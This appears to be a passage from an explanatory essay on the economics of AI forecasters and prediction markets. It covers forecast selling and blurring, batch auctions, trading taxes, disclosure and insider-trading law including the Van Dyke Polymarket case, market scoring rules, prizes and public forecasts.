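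One remedy is to forecast what people can't influence. The 38 million text messages about the 2025 monsoon couldn't change the rain, so the researchers could check their forecasts against rain gauges. If they had forecast crop failures instead, farmers who avoided a failure by waiting for the real rains would have made the forecasts look less accurate. India's 2026 warning of a weak monsoon can be checked the same way. If contingency plans keep food cheap, shoppers may think the warning was exaggerated, but rainfall records will still show whether it was right.

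Where people can influence the event, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions, such as "60% if nobody acts, 10% with full precautions". These tell an official what the precautions would achieve. Levmore points out that conditional predictions are hard to disprove. Only one of the two conditions occurs, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. If some regions take precautions and others don't, comparing them gives a partial check, although the regions that act may have been in the most danger to begin with.

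Levmore doubts that the problem is always serious. The student who passes may well thank the teacher, and people often value a precaution for its own sake. Politicians can also err in the other direction. A leader who warns of an enemy and builds up an army may provoke the enemy into arming, and then seem wise for having predicted it. Levmore suggests that the cleanest way to learn who forecasts well is to have forecasters make their predictions in a black box, where nobody can react to them. Such forecasts can't improve decisions, so the test has to use different questions from the ones people need answered.

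## What would tie the reward for foresight to its social value?

Someone who builds a better AI forecaster can trade on its forecasts, sell them or publish them, and the most profitable choice is often not the one that helps other people most. Exchanges, lawmakers and charities can change that by redesigning markets, taxing trades, restricting what people may trade on, or paying for forecasts.

### Trade, sell or publish?

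Suppose the owner of a perfect frost forecast can sell it to 1,000 growers, who would each save $14 a night by using it. At $10 each, the growers pay $10,000 a night and each still gains $4. Trading on the forecast earns an average of $42 per frost contract. If other people offer only 50 contracts at the wrong price, trading earns $2,100, so selling the forecast earns more. If they offer 1,000, trading earns $42,000, and the owner will keep the forecast secret at least until the trades are done.

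An owner with little money can't trade 1,000 contracts, which is another reason to sell. But an owner with a large edge can soon win enough to trade that many. With $3,000, the owner can buy 100 contracts on a frost night. On a mild night the same money covers the possible losses from selling about 43. The average gain is $3,000, so on average the owner's money doubles in one night. Preseen's founder reported starting with $35 and stopping because there were no more wrong prices to trade on, not for lack of money. Capital matters more for a forecast about next year, because each bet ties up money until the event.

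Customers now pay very little for an AI forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, FutureSearch charged $8 for an answer in five minutes, while a team of human superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars for weeks of work. Even $8 is too much for a single grower who saves $6.40 from a forecast that is right 80% of the time, but two such growers who split the price both gain.

Buyers can pass a probability on for free, which is a problem for sellers. Selling answers to custom questions partly avoids this, because one customer's answer may be of little use to others. Alexander adds that customers can ask an AI forecaster the question they mean. In a prediction market, other traders profit when a contract's wording differs from what buyers assume.

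### Why sellers may blur a forecast

Unlike growers, traders who buy the same forecast compete with each other. In *A Monopolistic Market for Information* (1986), Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer showed that a forecast becomes less valuable to each buyer as more buyers trade on it, because their trades reveal it through the price. A seller may therefore earn more by deliberately adding different errors to each buyer's copy.

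A market model that Albert Kyle published in 1985 shows how large this effect can be. A dealer sees only the total of everyone's orders, including orders from people with no information, and sets the price at the best estimate of what the asset is worth. A lone trader with a perfect forecast buys cautiously so as not to give it away. If that trader earns $50,000 on average, *n* risk-neutral traders with their own versions of the forecast earn a combined

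$100,000 × √(nk) / (2 + (n − 1)k)

Here *k* is the share of the variation in each trader's version of the forecast that comes from the truth rather than errors, so k = 1 is a perfect forecast. With *n* buyers, the price reveals a share nk / (2 + (n − 1)k) of what the perfect forecast would reveal. When there are more than three buyers, profits are highest at k = 2 / (n − 1).

| Buyers | Combined profit, perfect forecast | Price reveals | Combined profit, best blurred version | Price reveals |
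|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | 50% | – | – |
| 10 | $28,700 | 91% | $37,300 | 56% |
| 100 | $9,900 | 99% | $35,500 | 51% |

A seller could charge the buyers at most their combined profit. In this model, the seller does best with a single buyer. If there are many buyers, the seller earns more by adding large errors to each copy of the forecast. With 100 buyers, the typical error in each copy is about seven times as large as the typical change it predicts. Selling to several buyers makes more sense when no single buyer has enough money, or will take enough risk, to use the forecast fully.

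Blurring a forecast leaves people who learn only from the price with about half of its information instead of nearly all of it. It could also hurt growers, who get nothing from a forecast that is right 60% of the time. A seller would like to give growers the exact version and traders the blurred one, but a trader can pose as a grower. The seller may then blur every copy, or charge a price that only traders will pay. Leaderboards limit blurring, since a seller who degrades the public version will score worse.

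The owner can also run an investment fund that lets customers profit from the forecast without seeing it. Publishing brings in no money directly, but it can build a reputation, and a speculator who has already bought an asset gains when others believe the forecast. Owners who want the most profit will therefore usually publish late, if at all.

### Batch auctions

In a batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trades them all at one price. It picks the price at which people want to buy as many shares as others want to sell, and ignores which orders arrived first within the interval. Budish and colleagues proposed this to end the races to trade against out-of-date quotes.

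In the earlier example, a market maker offers 500 shares at $10.01 when news raises their value to $10.05. The market maker now has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it cancels too late, five rivals each try to buy all 500 shares. Demand exceeds supply at any price below $10.05, so the price rises to $10.05. The market maker loses nothing, and no rival gains by being first.

Speed would matter only when news arrives just before an interval closes. If the interval is a tenth of a second, a firm 5 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits from that lead on about one in 20,000 pieces of news, so it has little reason to pay for it.

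Batch auctions remove the reward for reacting to news that everyone has, but keep most of the reward for finding news that nobody else has. A trader who alone knows that a harvest is failing still profits because no rivals bid the price up.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They assume that market makers would pass the whole saving on to investors, and they leave out whatever firms would save on cables and computers. No exchange had tried the change in the London market they studied.

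Taiwan moved the other way in March 2020, when its stock exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading, which most other large exchanges use. A whole national market can therefore run on batch auctions. But a simple comparison of trading costs before and after the switch is weak evidence about the design, because five seconds is 50 times as long as the interval in the example and the switch came during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic.

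The main obstacle is getting exchanges to adopt it. They sell fast connections, and an exchange that adopts it alone may lose customers who want to trade immediately. Some have instead proposed "speed bumps", which delay certain messages by a fraction of a second. Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators have ruled on several of these proposals without reaching a broad consensus.

For AI forecasters, the interval could be much longer. Language models are too slow to race against headline-reading programs when a statistics office publishes a figure. A prediction market that held one auction ten minutes after the release would let the slower systems compete on how well they understood the figure. Traders who wanted to exit a position sooner would have to wait. The auction also wouldn't stop ten funds from each spending heavily to forecast the same figure a week early.

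### A tax on trades

A tax on each trade discourages people from trading on small, brief advantages. With a tax of 0.1% on every purchase and sale, a fund that buys and sells its whole portfolio each day pays about 50% of its value in a year of 250 trading days, while a fund that does so once a year pays 0.2%. John Maynard Keynes suggested such a tax for American shares in 1936, and James Tobin later proposed one for currencies.

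The tax partly fits Posner and Weyl's result that traders have too much reason to correct small errors and too little to correct large ones. A sniper who gains 4 cents on a $10.01 share would lose money under a 0.5% tax, which costs 5 cents. A trader who foresees a 5% rise would still keep most of the profit.

But the tax doesn't depend on whether a trade is useful. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, when a forecast costs $100, enough traders buy it for the price to reveal 78% of it. If a tax takes another $50 from each buyer's expected gain, traders treat the forecast roughly as if it cost $150, and the price reveals about 65%. Growers and lenders who read the price then learn less. Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer already works like such a tax, and it is highest, at 1.75 cents a contract, for events priced near 50%.

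Traders can also avoid the tax. Sweden taxed share trades from 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986. The economist Steven Umlauf found that 60% of the trading in Sweden's 11 most active shares then moved to London. The government abolished the tax in 1991. Britain has kept a 0.5% duty on share purchases for decades, but exempts firms that act as intermediaries. The speed races in London in 2015 took place while this duty was in force.

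France's 2012 tax on purchases of large companies' shares gives another test. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that shares moved from short-term to long-term investors, as supporters had hoped. They found no sign that this made the market work better, and the drop in trading made the shares harder to buy and sell. The evidence therefore suggests that a tax can reduce trading, but gives little support to the claim that it mainly removes wasteful trading.

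### Must a buyer reveal what they know?

The law could instead act on particular kinds of knowledge. The classic American case is *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). Early one morning in February 1815, the merchant Hector Organ learned in New Orleans that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. The war had blocked exports, so peace would raise the price of tobacco. Organ bought 111 large barrels of it from the firm Laidlaw, whose partner asked whether there was any news that might affect the price. The news became public that same morning, the price rose by 30% to 50%, and Laidlaw took the tobacco back.

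The US Supreme Court held that a buyer has no general duty to reveal such news, though neither side may deceive the other. It sent the case back so that a jury could decide whether Organ had deceived the seller. Organ's news was almost pure foreknowledge. The whole city would have it within hours, and nobody could grow or ship more tobacco in that time, so his profit was a transfer from the seller.

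The legal scholar Anthony Kronman defended a right to stay silent in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978), but only for people who deliberately spent money or effort to get their information. A company that surveys land for minerals would stop surveying if it had to tell the owner the results before buying. People who learn something by chance would have learned it anyway, so society loses nothing by requiring them to disclose it. Under this distinction, an AI forecaster's information clearly counts as deliberately acquired.

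Kronman's test rewards effort, whether or not the result is useful. Under it, a firm that spends $1 million to learn tomorrow's news tonight deserves its reward as much as one that spends the same amount to find a mineral deposit. Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) addresses this problem by distinguishing information that raises the value of what people trade from information that only gives one side an advantage. When people may keep what they learn to themselves, they tend to spend too much on learning it, because part of their gain comes at the other side's expense.

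Shavell found that sellers and buyers need different disclosure rules. A seller who has to disclose still gains from useful information, since a buyer pays more for land with a known mineral deposit. A duty to disclose therefore leaves the seller with roughly the right incentive to look for such information. A buyer who has to disclose pays the full value and earns nothing from surveying the land, so the same duty would stop buyers from looking.

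On an exchange, a buyer doesn't know who the seller is and can't tell them anything before the trade. Judges would also struggle to work out which forecasts are useful. The law has therefore concentrated on the narrower question of whether the trader had a right to use the information.

### Inside information in prediction markets

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) applies Rule 180.1, modelled on the rule against insider trading in shares. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's (2026) summary of a speech, Miller of the CFTC called its use in prediction markets "a straightforward application of the law". The theory behind it is misappropriation, which means using confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. Someone who trades on a forecast built from public documents breaches no such duty, however much better informed they are than the other side.

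The largest test so far is the Manhattan trial of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant. Prosecutors say that he helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and that he turned $33,934 into more than $400,000 by betting on the raid through Polymarket, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty to charges that include commodities fraud, wire fraud and theft of government information. Jury selection began on 7 December 2026.

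The case depends partly on whether bets on Maduro's capture are swaps, the type of financial contract that commodities law covers. Prosecutors argue that the contracts "are inherently economic" and so qualify (Tupikova, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, 2026). The court has left the question for the trial (Tupikova, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, 2026). The lawyer Tamara de Silva doubts that the CFTC's rule is ready to police prediction markets (*CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*, 2026).

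If the allegations are true, a ban would match private reward to social value well. Such a bet produces no information that the government lacks, and a jump in the price could have warned Maduro. The reward was large because outsiders thought the raid unlikely, so turning $33,934 into $400,000 meant paying only about 8 cents for each dollar collected.

Enforcement depends on knowing who is trading. A new CFTC rule makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities, and reporting will change from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). In June, Kalshi began requiring proof of employment from traders in sensitive markets (The Block, *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*). Bills in Congress would reward whistleblowers (Bulusu, *US lawmakers introduce bill to crack down on insider trading*, 2026) and bar the president,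 members of Congress and Supreme Court justices from prediction markets (Tupikova, *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets*, 2026).

Lawmakers could also ban contracts on whole subjects. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and individual deaths. The House had not yet voted at the time of *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026). On 4 December the CFTC chose to judge contracts case by case. Its final rule replaces a proposed blanket ban with a public-interest test, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). The test applies only when a sensitive activity itself determines who gets paid, so it would not cover a contract on the oil price even if a war were driving the price.

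A ban on war contracts would remove the markets where insiders seem to do the most harm, but also the ones that Schwarz found most useful to outsiders such as shipping companies. Polymarket's chief executive has defended these markets as useful in that way. An AI forecaster that reads only public sources would lose its reward along with the insiders, and shippers would need another way to get the odds.

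### Paying for accuracy

A government, charity or company that wants odds on a neglected question can pay for them directly. The economist Robin Hanson designed a way to do this with an automated dealer who is always ready to trade, so the market needs no gamblers to supply the profits. The dealer uses what Hanson called the logarithmic market scoring rule. Begin and colleagues used it in their experiments with language models. If traders hold q₁ "Yes" contracts and q₂ "No" contracts, each paying $1 if right, the total they have paid is fixed by

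C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

and anyone who buys more pays the increase in C. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how much money it takes to move the price.

Suppose b = 100, the price starts at 50 cents, and a forecaster knows that the true chance is 80%. Buying 138.63 "Yes" contracts for $91.63 moves the price to 80 cents. If the event happens, the forecaster collects $138.63 and gains $47.00. Otherwise, the forecaster loses the $91.63. The average gain is 0.8 × $47.00 − 0.2 × $91.63 = $19.27.

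The forecaster earns the most on average by moving the price to the true probability and stopping there. Moving it only to 70 cents would earn an average of $16.70, and moving it to 90 cents would earn $14.83. The rule therefore gives forecasters who don't mind risk a reason to be honest.

A trader's gain from moving the price is 100 × ln(new price / old price), using the price of whichever outcome occurs. If someone else later moves "Yes" from 80 to 99 cents and the event happens, that trader gains $21.31, and the sponsor has paid $68.31 in total. The sponsor pays only for the improvement between the first price and the last, however many people trade. The price can't go above $1, so the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2 = $69.31.

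Cheap AI makes such markets affordable. In this example, the sponsor can cover a forecaster's $8 research cost with a *b* of about 42, risking at most $29. Covering $20,000 of human research would take a *b* of about 104,000 and put up to $72,000 at risk. Markets like Kalshi's weekly Covid-19 questions, which attracted too few gamblers, might therefore work with AI traders and a small subsidy.

However, a sponsor who needs only a forecast based on public documents can get one from an AI for $8. The market is worth the extra cost if some traders know things that aren't in any document, or if the sponsor can't tell which forecaster is best. It also protects against people who want to mislead the sponsor, because false trades cost them money. Begin and colleagues compared markets with open debates among ten small language models. With one model instructed to mislead, debate gave the right answer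 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With nine, debate fell to 44.0% and the market to 59.6%.

Sponsors would also need a mix of AI systems, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, cut the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without lowering accuracy. Begin and colleagues suggest that exchanges measure this overlap and consider making traders disclose which model they use.

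Questions that take longer to resolve are more expensive. A forecaster who puts up $91.63 for four years gives up about $19.75 in interest at 5% a year, which is more than the average gain of $19.27. Forecasters who read the same document at the same time also have to race, because the first to move the price gets paid. Holding batch auctions at regular intervals would make speed matter less.

### Paying for better decisions

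Hanson's rule rewards forecasters for making the price more accurate, whether or not the added accuracy is useful. The frost grower protects the crop whenever the chance of frost exceeds 20%. With b = 100, a forecaster who moved the price from 30 cents to the correct 80 cents would earn $53.41 on average, although the grower would protect the crop at either price. Moving it from 22 cents to the correct 18 cents would earn only 49 cents on average, but it would lead the grower to leave the crop uncovered. That saves each grower $2 on average, or $20,000 for 10,000 growers.

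The sponsor could instead pay the forecaster a share of what the forecast saves. Without a forecast, the grower spends $20 every night to protect the crop. If the forecaster gives an all-clear and the night is mild, the grower saves that $20, and a forecaster with a 10% share receives $2. If frost comes after an all-clear, the grower saves $20 but loses a $100 crop, so the forecaster pays 10% of the $80 net loss, or $8. When the chance of frost is *p*, an all-clear earns the forecaster an average of 10% × ($20 − $100*p*), which is positive only when *p* is below 20%. The forecaster therefore gives an all-clear exactly when the grower is better off, on average, leaving the crop unprotected.

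| The forecast is right on | Trader gains, per contract | Forecaster with a 10% share gains, per grower |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of nights | $8.40 | $0 |
| 80% of nights | $25.20 | $0.64 |
| 100% of nights | $42.00 | $1.40 |

The forecaster's income now grows with the number of growers the forecasts help. A forecast that is right 60% of the time is profitable to trade on but useless to growers, so it earns the forecaster nothing.

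This kind of contract is harder to write than a bet. The sponsor has to know what growers would have done without the forecast, and growers whose protection costs $30 need an all-clear at a different probability. The forecaster also needs enough money to pay after a bad night. In Lave's raisin example, the savings would mislead the sponsor, because better forecasts lowered the price and left growers worse off, while buyers gained more than growers lost. The approach suits decisions that many people make repeatedly and in the same way.

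### Prizes

Selling a forecast excludes people who would benefit from it. Suppose the perfect frost forecast is worth between nothing and $28 a night to different growers, with 1,000 growers spread evenly across that range. A single seller earns the most by charging $14. Half the growers buy, so the seller collects $7,000. The other half go without, although sharing the forecast with them would cost nothing and save them $3,500 in total. If the forecast costs $8,000 to produce, nobody will sell it, even though giving it to everyone would be worth $14,000.

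A government could offer a reward of $8,000 or more on condition that the forecast is free. The British Parliament paid such rewards for inventions in the 18th and 19th centuries, including £30,000 to Edward Jenner for the smallpox vaccine. Shavell and van Ypersele's *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* recounts this history and uses a model to compare rewards with patents, which let inventors charge high prices for a time.

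Shavell and van Ypersele find that neither rewards nor patents are always better. The government has to set a reward without knowing exactly what an invention is worth, so it may pay too much for a poor idea and too little for a good one. A patent leaves that judgement to customers, an advantage that John Stuart Mill stressed. Shavell and van Ypersele show that letting inventors choose between a reward and a patent is better than offering patents alone. Basing the reward on how many people use the invention improves it further, because use is some evidence of value. The government could similarly let a forecaster choose between selling subscriptions and receiving a public payment for each grower who consults a free forecast, though it would have to verify that the growers were real.

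Accuracy prizes that go only to the best forecaster also encourage exaggeration. Suppose ten people know an event has an 80% chance, and one prize goes to whoever gave the highest probability to the actual outcome. If all of them say 80%, each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one says 100% and the rest say 80%, that person wins 80% of the time. Scoring over many questions reduces the temptation to exaggerate, because one confident mistake can ruin a forecaster's average, but someone who is behind near the end may still be tempted. Paying every contestant according to score avoids the problem. A single large prize also encourages the overspending in Corchón's contest model, where ten equal rivals together spend nine-tenths of the prize's value.

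### Free public forecasts

Every grower can afford a free forecast from a public agency, and readers don't have to wonder whether the forecaster is betting against them. One forecast can also serve any number of people, as India's monsoon messages served 38 million farmers. Publishing a forecast ends the profit from trading on the same information, provided everyone gets it at the same moment. If some traders receive it even a second early, traders will compete to get it first.

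An agency that publishes its forecasts on a fixed schedule, early enough for growers to prepare, also lets farmers and insurers agree on contracts before each forecast comes out.

Public forecasts have weaknesses that markets don't. Officials choose the questions and may avoid embarrassing ones, such as whether their own policy will fail. If everyone relies on one forecast, everyone shares its errors. A free forecast can also drive out private ones that were better for particular users. Governments can reduce these risks by publishing the data behind a forecast and the record of its past accuracy, so that others can check it or build their own.

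The low price of AI forecasts makes more public questions affordable. Germany has 400 districts. At $8 a forecast, a health ministry could ask how likely Covid-19 admissions are to exceed each district's spare hospital beds next week, and publish all the answers, for $3,200 a week. The ministry would still have to score the forecasts through at least one winter before hospitals planned around them, because a system that forecasts elections well may not forecast local infections well.
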